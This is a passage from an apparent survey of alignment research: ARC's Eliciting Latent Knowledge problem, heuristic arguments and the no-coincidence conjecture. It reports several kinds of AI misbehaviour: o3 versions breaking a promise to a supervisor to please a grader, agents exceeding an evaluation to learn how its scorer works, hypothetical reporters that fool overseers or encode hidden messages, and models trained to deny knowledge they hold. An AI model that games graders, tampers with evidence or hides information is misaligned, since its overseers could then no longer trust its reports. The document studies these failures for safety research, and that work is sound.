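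Demski answered that a builder could reply with this very argument or run the experiment. Turner agreed that his complaint was about how he remembered people usually playing the game. They still disagreed about how much experiments on today's networks can reveal about much more capable ones. Demski thought a large enough network might contain the unwanted drive from the start, and training would then have to select actively against it. He would consider the problem of deception basically solved if researchers had a measure of simplicity that reliably ruled out networks that model their own training.

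### The old stories and the evidence of 2026

When Christiano wrote his essay, he did not know whether or when models would start pursuing good ratings at the expense of what the ratings were for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for this tendency in OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

The tendency stays hidden as long as the grader, the program that scores the model's work, rewards what the developers want, so the researchers created a conflict. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished. They then tested the models on a task where a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish only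 by breaking the promise. A late version of o3 broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from earlier in the same training run, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78 as reinforcement learning went on.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model the public used. Højmark and colleagues also measured harmless habits, such as which quotation marks a model uses in code. Sensitivity to the grader rose clearly on two of their four main coding tests, but the evidence was mixed on the other two. They tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it mostly identified the right target.

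The results are evidence against the hope that a model will not develop a drive to please the grader if developers simply let reinforcement learning run. They do not refute Turner's conjecture, which depended on carefully shaping the first rewards.

Evidence from outside a designed experiment supports the same conclusion. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) studied an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents went far beyond the tasks of a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, more than to find the answers themselves.

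Systems have therefore pursued their evaluators' approval against their developers' wishes, as in the first part of the human-feedback story. The evidence is weaker for the second part, that people cannot see what the system is doing, because investigators in both cases could often read the motive in the models' written reasoning. Neither case bears on the story about a model made of atoms, which Christiano never expected to happen literally in a real network.

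## Latent knowledge and the search for an honest reporter

In December 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu played this game in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, on the problem that imitative generalization had failed to solve. They went through nine training strategies and described a way each could fail.

### The vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and too many mechanical devices for a person to operate well, so an AI system operates them. A network called the predictor takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video that the camera would record next. As in Christiano's human-feedback example, the system searches for actions whose predicted video people would rate highly.

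That search could again find a plan that only looks good, such as one that swaps the diamond for a fake or feeds the camera a false picture. More cameras would help against a less capable system, but a more capable one might find a plan that looks good on all of them, so the owners would have to keep adding safeguards as their own security system improved.

But the predictor's calculations must represent the fake, so developers could add a second output, called a reporter, that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on situations that people fully understand, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and tampers only in obvious ways, and hope that it still answers honestly where people cannot check.

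### Two reporters with the same loss

To test this strategy, the breaker has to say how the predictor works inside. Christiano, Cotra and Xu assume it uses a Bayes net, which is a set of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a rule that gives the probability of its values from the variables pointing to it. They assume people also think with a Bayes net, but with different variables. The human net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what occupies each point in space.

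A reporter called the direct translator goes through these points, finds the diamond and gives the matching human value. Another, the human simulator, takes only the predicted video, works out what a person watching it would conclude, and gives that as its answer. Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, they would answer as follows:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
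|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A robber takes it and holds up a crude picture | An obvious picture | No | No | Yes |
| A robber takes it and feeds the camera a perfect forgery | The diamond | No | Yes | No |

The reporters give different answers only about the perfect forgery, and the training data omit that case because nobody would know to label it "no". Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so they have the same loss. If someone included a perfect forgery by mistake, they would label it "yes", and the human simulator would have the lower loss. If a system relies on the human simulator, its search will again favor plans that fool the camera.

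Christiano and his coauthors mostly set labeling mistakes aside. They see several ways to reduce these mistakes, such as penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that another is better. Even with perfect labels, the two reporters would still do equally well in training.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* does not define what it means for a network to "know" something. It accepts a counterexample only if the model clearly understands the question, its answer is plainly false, and some feature of its calculations tracks the truth and helps it predict. Doubtful cases are left to human judgment. The lack of a definition would be a serious gap in a proof that a strategy is safe. It matters less in a search for failures, because some cases are clear, such as a model that correctly predicts the results of a theft while denying that the theft happened.

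### Labelers who know more

One way to break the tie is to get labels from someone who knows more than the camera shows. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then say what really happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong in training, but a more careful human simulator that checks all hundred flaws gets it right. It will still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person knows. This counterexample assumes that the predictor has knowledge that no person has.

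AI assistants could teach people what they don't know by running experiments and explaining the results. Christiano, Cotra and Xu grant that the assistants are honest and competent, but object that training them could take too much computing. They assume that, for the same amount of computing, gradient descent can discover things that explainable science cannot. For example, gradient descent might need far less computing to learn to predict how proteins fold than any process would need to learn to explain why each one folds as it does. Assistants able to teach people everything the predictor knows would then take much more computing to train than the predictor itself, and the result would not be competitive. Imitative generalization might close this gap, but the best model it finds may contain no variable for diamonds.

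Many readers suggested adding more sensors. Developers could hide some of them from the predictor and show their readings only to the labelers. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* replies that a human simulator can guess where the hidden sensors are, predict their readings, and answer as a person who saw all the readings would.

Another suggestion was to have an AI look for an experiment that exposes the tampering. Such an AI might tamper with the sensors itself to make an innocent scene look suspicious, so the developers would count only short experiments as evidence. ARC's counterexample supposes that if a system tampers for 10N + 100 steps, exposing it takes N steps. Exposing 200 steps of tampering would then take 10 steps, but exposing 3,100 would take 300, which is longer than it takes to fake suspicious evidence from scratch. The developers would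 therefore disregard the experiments that expose the worst tampering, and the scene would look innocent.

### Penalties on the reporter

If no data can separate the two reporters, developers can look inside them. They add a penalty to the training objective, which becomes

loss on the questions + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the loss is the same for both reporters, training should favor whichever has the smaller penalty. The builder needs a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

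Penalizing complexity could favor the direct translator, which only needs to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, over the human simulator, which has to contain an entire human model of the world. The penalty fails when the predictor's model is different enough from the human one, because the human model has a fixed size and the translation grows with the distance between the two. Christiano and his coauthors show this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. People in this world see only how many cells are on in each large block, and explain the numbers by a few kinds of moving object. The direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, so doubling the number of cells in every object doubles the space the patterns take. The rules people use to describe how the objects behave grow more slowly, so the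 human simulator is simpler when the objects are large enough. This counterexample assumes that the mismatch between the models has no limit.

A penalty on computing time might work better, since the human simulator has to reason through the human model while the direct translator might just look up the answer. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, looking up an answer may mean reading a large share of them. The breaker must also assume that the training questions never require the human simulator to do very hard reasoning, and ARC was less sure of this. The direct translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done, so with a clever choice of questions, answering honestly might take the least computation. Such questions are hard to find. Decrypting a message, for example, is hard enough to defeat the human simulator, but it would probably defeat the direct translator as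 well.

Developers could also penalize a reporter for relying on "downstream" variables, which the predictor calculates late. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor calculates last. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips an hour later. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has calculated the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has calculated whether the screen will rip.

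The breaker responds with a more careful robber, who first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is compromised, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the theft may or may not happen. A reporter that stops at the first clue that settles either the truth or what people will believe will answer "yes" and incur a smaller penalty than an honest one. The breaker is assuming that a predictor can sometimes determine what people will believe before it determines what is true.

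Another penalty applies to reporters that would give plausible answers with many different predictors. A direct translator works only with the predictor whose variables it reads, whereas a human simulator works with any predictor that outputs a video. A human simulator can escape the penalty by checking a few details of the predictor and giving nonsense answers if they have changed. Memorizing those details takes little space if the predictor is enormous but has a short description, as a few physical laws describe a vast number of atoms.

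### Checking answers against each other

The last strategy compares a reporter's answers across many situations. Suppose the vault's AI rarely stops a robber and rarely tampers with the camera, so people expect the diamond to look safe only about 2% of the time. Some plans include an innocent-looking action, X, such as repeatedly reading one memory location. The predictor has learned that X leads to successful tampering 49% of the time, but people still think the chance is 1%.

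When a plan includes X, the diamond therefore looks safe about half the time. A human simulator explains each of these videos as a person would, reporting with about equal probability that the vault stopped the robber or that someone tampered with the camera. Over many plans, it reports each explanation about 25% of the time but almost never both, whereas independent reports would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defense in 1%, with no such correlation between them. Developers who penalize the suspicious correlation would favor the direct translator.

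A dishonest reporter could learn to adjust its answers until the correlation disappears. The adjustment depends on which way people's expectations are wrong. A model only twice the size of the human one might reveal this without many runs of the whole predictor, and it would take almost no compute next to a predictor a trillion times larger. The counterexample assumes that such shortcuts exist for every check that people can think of. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call this argument "very far from watertight". They were most excited about a related idea, which is to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent.

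### What the prize contest added

Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited other people to play the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* combined the assumptions into one very unfavorable world and offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that would still work there. A builder could also win by showing that some of the assumptions contradict each other.

The assumption that a predictor can have a shorter description than the human model looks questionable, because a predictor that forecasts what people do must contain a detailed description of people. Christiano and his coauthors noticed this and doubted that it would save the penalty on working with many predictors, but did not consider the question settled.

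*ELK prize results* reports that the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions, worth $274,000 in all. A proposal generally won a prize if the breaker needed a new assumption to defeat it. The largest group of winning proposals would reward a reporter whose answers help another AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state, because true answers should carry a lot of information in a convenient form. But a reporter can also send information in code, using its answers to questions that the video leaves open. For example, it could vary its claims about the far side of the moon, and the other AI could learn to decode them. To defeat these proposals, the breaker must assume that a reporter can do this easily even when developers limit its wording and check its answers for consistency.

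Sam Marks proposed penalizing abrupt changes in the answers. In a hypothetical series of thefts, the robber puts up a false screen faster each time, until he can do it between two frames of video. The direct translator answers "no" throughout, while the human simulator suddenly switches to "yes". The penalty fails if the predictor stores its knowledge in something like sentences, because inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning.

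Several entrants proposed starting with a predictor so simple that honesty is the easiest policy for the reporter, then gradually enlarging the predictor and updating the reporter at each step. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) notes that many machine-learning researchers also hope that small updates will preserve the honesty of a system trained to be honest early. In ARC's counterexample, the growing predictor begins to use a second, very different way of modeling the world. Staying honest then requires the reporter to learn a whole new translation at once, and adding a human simulator for the new part is easier.

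Most entries used approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC found a counterexample to every group of winning entries. Each extra assumption should make the remaining failure story somewhat less plausible, but the method provides no way to measure how much less. When the report came out, Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%.

### Why the question leaves out goals

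People ask the reporter about a diamond, so they do not need to know whether the AI is lying, what it is trying to do, or whether it is an agent. If an honest reporter answers "no", they can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu list the topics this lets them postpone, including agency, decision theory and the complexity of human values. They expect some of these to come up again, but think it is hard to say what a solution should look like before meeting a concrete case that needs one. They also credit earlier work in agent foundations. Soares's diamond-making program failed because nobody could locate the carbon in an opaque world-model, and researchers at MIRI had studied this problem, called ontology identification, long before ARC did. ARC's version is narrower, since it considers models trained by gradient descent and asks only for answers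 to plain questions with no real ambiguity.

Rejecting bad plans may be enough to run a vault, but a very capable AI could have effects that people today do not know how to judge. ARC proposes a chain of delegation. A person uses honest answers about ordinary facts, such as who has eaten and who is unhurt, to choose the possible version of herself tomorrow whom she trusts most. The AI then predicts whom that person would choose, and so on, until the chain reaches someone wise enough to judge the long-term results. Honest answers about such facts would not expose every danger along the way. An advertisement might change someone's values over five years without anything looking wrong at any point. ARC's ideas for handling this are much less developed than its work on the vault.

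The counterexamples treat the predictor as a system that only draws inferences, but a real one might contain a part that pursues goals or learns new models as it runs. The reporter might be unable to read what that part knows. ARC postponed this case because it expected any solution to build on a solution to the simpler one, though it did not know whether the simpler case made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. Even a complete solution to ELK would leave some questions about goals open, because a system trained to pursue the outcomes that look best given honest answers could still be deceptively aligned.

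### Experiments on hidden knowledge

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a small version of the tie between the two reporters. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, making 96 "quirky" models. Each model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and makes systematic mistakes if it contains the name Bob. On addition problems, for instance, a model given Bob's name accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high.

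The researchers then trained probes, simple linear classifiers that use a model's internal activity at one layer to predict whether a statement is true. They used only Alice's examples, where the model's answer is also the right answer. A probe could therefore learn to detect either the right answer or the model's answer, so the researchers tested it on Bob's examples to find out which it had learned.

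The researchers scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the hardest test, they trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. Probes that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and probes that had learned the truth from Alice's examples scored 0.87. The best method closed 75% of this gap, for a score of a little under 0.8, and it closed 89% when Bob's questions were no harder than the training questions. Probes on the middle layers tracked the truth most reliably. Knowing which examples to trust greatly improved a method that uses no labels, which closed 54% of the gap in the hardest test when the researchers fitted it to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they fitted it to all the examples together.

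Later experiments trained models to hide information. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, and kept the word out of the training data and the prompt. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by reading its internal activity. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and a larger group trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. Models in one family wrote replies suited to a female user but, when asked, denied knowing the user's sex. Another AI acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret. In every setting, the methods that helped the auditor most used only the model's text. The researchers wrote the beginning of a reply, and the model revealed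 the secret as it continued.

Work from 2026 comes closer to a general-purpose reporter. *Split Personality Training* (2026) adds a second persona to a model and trains that persona to reveal the model's latent knowledge. It also describes other projects that train a separate decoder to interpret a model's internal activity. *MechELK* (2026) locates internal features that seem to carry knowledge, changes them to test whether they affect the answer, and uses them to bring the knowledge out. It identified hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive.

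These results support the optimistic view that models often store the truth in a form that simple tools can read, but the experiments were far from the worst case. The experimenters had the right answers to score their methods against, and the secrets were easy for people to understand, such as a sum or a word. The quirky models were networks that could already give true answers and had been lightly adjusted to give false ones as well. None of the experiments involved a predictor whose concepts differed so much from human ones that translating them was harder than imitating a person. A decoder trained on human answers could also become a human simulator, which would pass any test whose answers the testers already believe.

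If Christiano, Cotra and Xu had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as suspect if even one of them reported tampering. They reason that a faulty reporter will most likely give the answer a person would believe, so a warning that no person would have given deserves attention even if only a minority of reporters give it. Mallen and colleagues similarly point out that a probe can be useful without being more accurate than people or the model's own answers, as long as it makes different mistakes.

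## Explanations that are weaker than proofs

In late 2022, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no strategy for ELK that hadn't been broken, it shifted its focus from what a model answers to why it behaves as it does. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes a model that often predicts that a smiling face will appear on camera. The model may make this prediction by inferring that a person is standing there and calculating how light reflects off their face, or by predicting that somebody will tamper with the camera. ARC wants explanations specific enough to tell these cases apart.

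The plan is to define "explanation" mathematically, find explanations for important behaviors, and then check whether a given instance of a behavior has the usual explanation. In the introduction to an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, Filan (2023) describes the hope that this would mathematically define a "mechanistic anomaly", a familiar behavior with an unusual internal cause.

A definition would also make finding explanations an ordinary search problem, because a program could score each candidate. People would not need to understand the result. For a network with 175 billion weights, ARC hopes that an explanation of similar size exists and that a computer can find it while training the network. Some explanations will be larger than the thing they explain. The rules of the Game of Life fit in about 200 bits, but explaining a regularity in the cells may require describing a pattern of 250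 cells. A program might still find that pattern with no more computation than the model uses to simulate the cells. ARC found this plausible but had no strong argument that it is always possible.

### Why neither proof nor testing is enough

Mathematical proof is an exact standard of justification, but it is too strict here. A proof about a large system has to rule out every interaction that could upset the conclusion. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, point out that proving how a large physical system will settle down would require proving that complex life is unlikely to evolve in it. They also suspect that many true statements have no proof at all. For example, suppose a function gives 0 or 1 for every whole number, with no pattern or bias. Almost certainly, for every n above 100, more than 1% of the values up to n are 1s, but proving this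 would require some pattern in the function.

Testing can give us confidence that a circuit behaves a certain way without explaining why it does. If a circuit outputs 1 on 1,000 random inputs, it very probably does so on most others, but the test would give the same result if somebody had scrambled the circuit's internal structure without changing its outputs. Using a fixed list of inputs instead of random ones would not help. The problem is that testing assumes untested inputs resemble tested ones, which is false for a model that behaves well only in tests.

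Some proofs don't explain much. Suppose a circuit takes ten bits and always outputs 1. If each output were a coin flip, the chance of this would be 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴. Checking all 1,024 inputs proves the fact, but leaves 1,024 steps that each came out right for no apparent reason. An explanation should therefore be short as well as convincing. Christiano and colleagues suggest scoring it by the logarithm of the probability it gives the fact, minus its own length. They don't think this exact formula is right, but under it the exhaustive check correctly scores no better than having no explanation.

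### The presumption of independence

A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a mathematical quantity X and a set of arguments π, and returns a best estimate of X, written G(X | π). It returns an estimate even when π is empty, whereas a proof checker need not return a verdict until it is given a proof. The estimator revises its estimate when an argument with relevant information is added to π.

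The estimator needs a default for quantities it has little information about. Christiano and colleagues propose that if nobody has given a reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate for the average of XY should be the average of X times the average of Y. They call this the presumption of independence. The mathematician Terence Tao had already stated essentially the same rule, and number theorists use it routinely. But *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) finds little earlier work on formalizing the rules for such arguments.

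The main example is twin primes, primes two apart such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N, or about 5,200 for N = 1,000,000. Smaller numbers are more often prime, and using 1/ln x for each number x raises the estimate to about 6,200.

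Divisibility is a reason to revise this estimate. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability ⅔ × ⅔ = 4/9, but x and x + 2 both do so only when x leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, which has probability ⅓. The ratio of these probabilities multiplies the estimate by ¾. The same calculation gives 15/16 for 5, and all the odd primes together give about 0.66. The total correction is 2 × 0.66, or about 1.32, which brings the estimate to roughly 8,250, compared with a true count of 8,169.

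A revision can also overturn an estimate. The first step of the argument would predict just as many primes x for which x + 1 is also prime. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The estimator's probabilities account for bad luck, but not for the chance that someone will point out a fact like this.

The cubic case of Fermat's last theorem is a less obvious example. If we treat cubes and sums of two cubes as independent, we should expect a³ + b³ = c³ to have about three solutions among positive integers up to a million, and infinitely many in all. There are none up to a million, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The absence is explained by an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Further work shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions there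 are none at all, and the estimated probability of a solution drops from 1 to 0. The independence estimate did better on a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. Euler conjectured in 1769 that this equation has no solutions, while the estimate gives infinitely many, very thinly spread. Mathematicians found a solution in 1988, and the smallest has d = 422,481.

### The same reasoning with two neurons

The step from primes to networks is easiest to see with two neurons. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Let X and Y be the inputs to two neurons, each following the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The problem is to find the average of ReLU(X) × ReLU(Y).

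The average of ReLU(X) alone is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, where π is the familiar number and not an argument. If nothing connects X and Y, the estimate for the product is 1/(2π), or about 0.16. Arguments can change it as follows:

| What the argument points out | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.16 |
| X and Y have a correlation of 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Y = X | 0.50 |
| Y = −X | 0 |

If Y = X, the product is X² half the time and zero otherwise. Since X² averages 1, the product averages one half. If Y = −X, one of the neurons is always at zero, so the product is always zero. In the second row, the correlation alone does not determine the answer, so the estimator needs another default assumption. The table follows Christiano and colleagues in treating the two variables as jointly normal, which assumes as little as possible beyond the correlation.

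Each neuron has the same average in all four rows, so studying the neurons one at a time would not distinguish the rows. A later ARC method, cumulant propagation in random networks, carries estimates like these from layer to layer.

### What a good estimator would have to do

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that an estimator should have:

1. Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
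2. Its estimates add up, so that G(aX + bY | π) = a G(X | π) + b G(Y | π).
3. It respects proofs. If someone can prove that X is never negative, some argument will keep the estimate of X from being negative.
4. Irrelevant arguments do not change its estimates.
5. Neither does repeating or reordering the arguments.
6. If no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related, its estimate of XY is the product of its estimates of X and Y.

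They knew of no estimator with all six properties. One simple candidate takes the midpoint between the best proven upper and lower bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, with definitions too complicated to prove anything about. The candidate gives each of the four combinations a probability of ½, so the probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1.

An early form of cumulant propagation has every property except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and Y has covariance 0.9 with both X and Z. Nobody has calculated the covariance of X with Z, so the method assumes it is zero. It then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square cannot be negative. The obvious repair is to guess that the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because X and Z are both correlated with Y. This raises the estimate to 0.42. But for relations among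 many variables at once, the researchers knew of no repair that avoids an exponential increase in computation.

They deliberately left out a seventh property, that arguments always improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimator starts with 0 for their sum. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so a valid argument has made the estimate worse. Someone who chose arguments to mislead the estimator could usually succeed. This matters for alignment because a search for explanations might favor the ones that make a model look safe.

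ARC researchers later considered a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. It is modeled on the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. In the example, an argument about A will move the estimate to either 1 or −1. Before receiving the argument, the estimator assigns these equal probability, so its expected future estimate is 0, the same as its present one. If the expected future estimate were higher, the present estimate would be too low. In symbols, the requirement is G(G(X | π, π′) | π) = G(X | π).

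Logical induction also assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, but it does not fill the gap. A logical inductor would not identify a good heuristic argument the first time it was given one, though it might eventually learn to rely on such arguments if they kept succeeding.

### The no-coincidence principle

Even a perfect estimator would be of little use if networks did things for no reason that anyone could state. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks such reasons exist, based on a principle from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from this principle. Gowers asked why mathematicians believe statements they cannot prove, such as that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. His answer was that if "an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics", there is a reason for it. If 3 made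 up 11% of the digits, there ought to be an explanation that would make this unsurprising. Nobody has seen a sign of one, so mathematicians expect 10%.

Chebyshev's bias looked like an exception. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than 1. Mathematicians took decades to find the reason. The primes and their powers, counted together, should divide evenly between the two remainders. The square of an odd prime always leaves 1, so the primes themselves must leave 3 more often to balance the count.

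Christiano and colleagues also sampled from 105 Wikipedia pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. This is weak evidence, as they acknowledge, because they judged their own arguments without a formal standard. Number theory may also be a favorable case, since mathematicians work on it because it has so much structure.

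The principle allows some unlikely facts to be true for no reason. Jacob Hilton of ARC gives a rule based on the length of a statement. Ten bits can pick out any of 1,024 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck. The principle applies when such facts are true much more often than luck would predict.

### A version precise enough to be false

ARC formulated an exact version in 2023, and Eric Neyman published it in February 2025. It concerns reversible circuits, which turn different strings of bits into different strings, so the output always determines the input. A reversible circuit on 3n bits has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros.

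If n = 30, there are 2⁶⁰ inputs that end in 30 zeros. If the circuit shuffles strings at random, each of these inputs has a 1 in 2³⁰ chance of giving an output that also ends in 30 zeros. About a billion should do so, and the probability that none does is roughly e to the power of minus one billion. Trying many circuits would not make it likely to find one with property P by chance. Even a circuit with 900 layers of 30 gates each can be specified in less than a million bits, so there are fewer than 2 to the power of one million such circuits, while the chance of this coincidence is about 1 in 2 to the power of 1.5 billion.

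Some circuits do have the property. One that flips every bit turns the 30 zeros into 30 ones, and a person who notices the flipping will no longer be surprised. The conjecture is that there is always something like this to notice. More exactly, it claims that there is an efficient program V, the verifier, which reads a circuit and a string of advice and then accepts or rejects:

- For every circuit with property P, some advice of reasonable length makes V accept. ("Reasonable" means that the length grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size.)
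- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice serves as the heuristic argument, and it can fall well short of a proof. For example, a circuit might leave the first n bits alone and scramble the other 2n. Then only 2ⁿ different strings matter, each with a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of ending in zeros again, so property P has a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. V should accept such a circuit when the advice identifies the untouched bits, even though P is usually false.

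If the second condition required 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. NP = coNP means, roughly, that whenever a search through exponentially many possibilities would find nothing, there is a short proof of this. ARC's conjecture is much weaker because V is allowed to make mistakes on unusual circuits.

ARC's first attempt used circuits that output 1 on every input. It failed because many kinds of random circuit do this anyway, and because V could test a few inputs and ignore the advice. For property P, V would need to test around 2ⁿ inputs to find one violation.

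A mathematician could refute the conjecture by showing that every efficient verifier fails on some circuit. Neyman notes that this would not require producing the circuit. Hilton adds that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if property P turned out to be common among random circuits, though he thinks this very unlikely. Somebody might also find a sampling trick that makes the conjecture true for an uninteresting reason, in which case ARC would revise it. Even if the conjecture is true, Neyman expects it to be unprovable from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance.

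*A computational no-coincidence principle* describes belief in the conjecture as "at least partly load-bearing" for ARC's agenda. If the conjecture is false, ARC might stop believing that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. If it is true, it supports the agenda less strongly, because it guarantees only that good advice exists, not that a computer can find it in a reasonable time. The advice also might not describe the circuit's structure in any natural way.

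Later results support the setting more than the conjecture itself. Neyman reports that in ARC's experiments with small reversible circuits, the circuits with property P had very obvious structure. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger forms, given one plausible extra assumption.

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) bring the question closer to machine learning. Calling a network's behavior a coincidence requires knowing what a typical network would do. They prove that very wide networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs exactly when each neuron's activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on standard normal inputs. ReLU fails this condition because it averages 0.40, but subtracting 0.40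 from it fixes this. They propose studying the conjecture in such networks. But networks get their structure from training, so random networks provide only a baseline for identifying that structure.

### How far to believe it

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts the principle and doubts even more that anyone can write down a formal language for all heuristic reasoning. Mathematicians have reasoned heuristically for centuries without producing such a language, and he thinks producing one would revolutionize mathematics. He also offers the Hadamard conjecture as a possible counterexample to the principle. It says that for every multiple of four, one can fill a square grid of that width with +1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but people at ARC looked for a simple reason and found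 none. ARC therefore has to believe that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed the reason.

One unexplained case does not refute the principle, since Chebyshev's bias also went unexplained for decades. But if ARC can always reply that the reason has not been found yet, examples from mathematics can never settle whether the principle is true. This is a good argument for the circuit version, where someone can at least propose a verifier and look for circuits on which it fails.

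*Steelmanning heuristic arguments* is by a former critic who spent three months at ARC without seeing why logic and statistics should share a theory. The no-coincidence principle changed his mind. If surprising behavior always has a reason in the code, a full account of the reasons must include both proofs ("this part always outputs 0") and statistics ("this part acts like a random scrambler"). He considers the twin primes largely a distraction. He still expects the most ambitious versions of the principle to fail. Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof, and cryptographers can hide the reason for a program's behavior behind a secret key.

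Christiano and colleagues partly answer the point about Gödel by requiring only that an estimator never become immovably certain that a true statement is false. They show that no estimator could become certain of every truth, but they know of no similar argument against this weaker requirement. Secret keys are a more practical problem, because a reason that nobody can find doesn't help in checking a network. ARC hopes to get around such obfuscation by watching the structure form during training.

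Christiano has since strengthened the claim. In 2026 he wrote that ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, one that involves no real-world data, using an estimator G_m(X | π) that also has a computing budget, m. If ARC can't explain some behavior of such a system, it can no longer say that the behavior was a brute fact.

There is little evidence from networks so far. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) still holds that there must be a structural reason whenever a network behaves very differently from what a good estimate for random networks predicts. But it acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem that requires finding such structure and giving it to an estimator. It says that good toy examples would be "a huge win" and continued failure "a huge red flag".

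## Predicting a network's behavior from its weights

In a June 2026 essay for the Alignment Research Center, Michael Winer describes how ARC hopes to use such explanations to align a powerful AI. Researchers would watch its training and detect structure as gradient descent adds it to the weights. They would turn this structure into advice for an estimator, which would calculate how likely the model is to do something catastrophic. Further training would then lower that estimate, just as ordinary training lowers the loss. The method could work even if nobody had seen the model do anything catastrophic.

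The plan has five ingredients:

1. **Mechanistic estimators** predict a network's behavior from its weights, without relying on samples of that behavior.
2. **Tools for finding structure** notice what training adds to the weights and convert it into advice that improves the estimates.
3. **A way to handle real data** is necessary because nobody can write down the distribution of inputs that a deployed model will receive.
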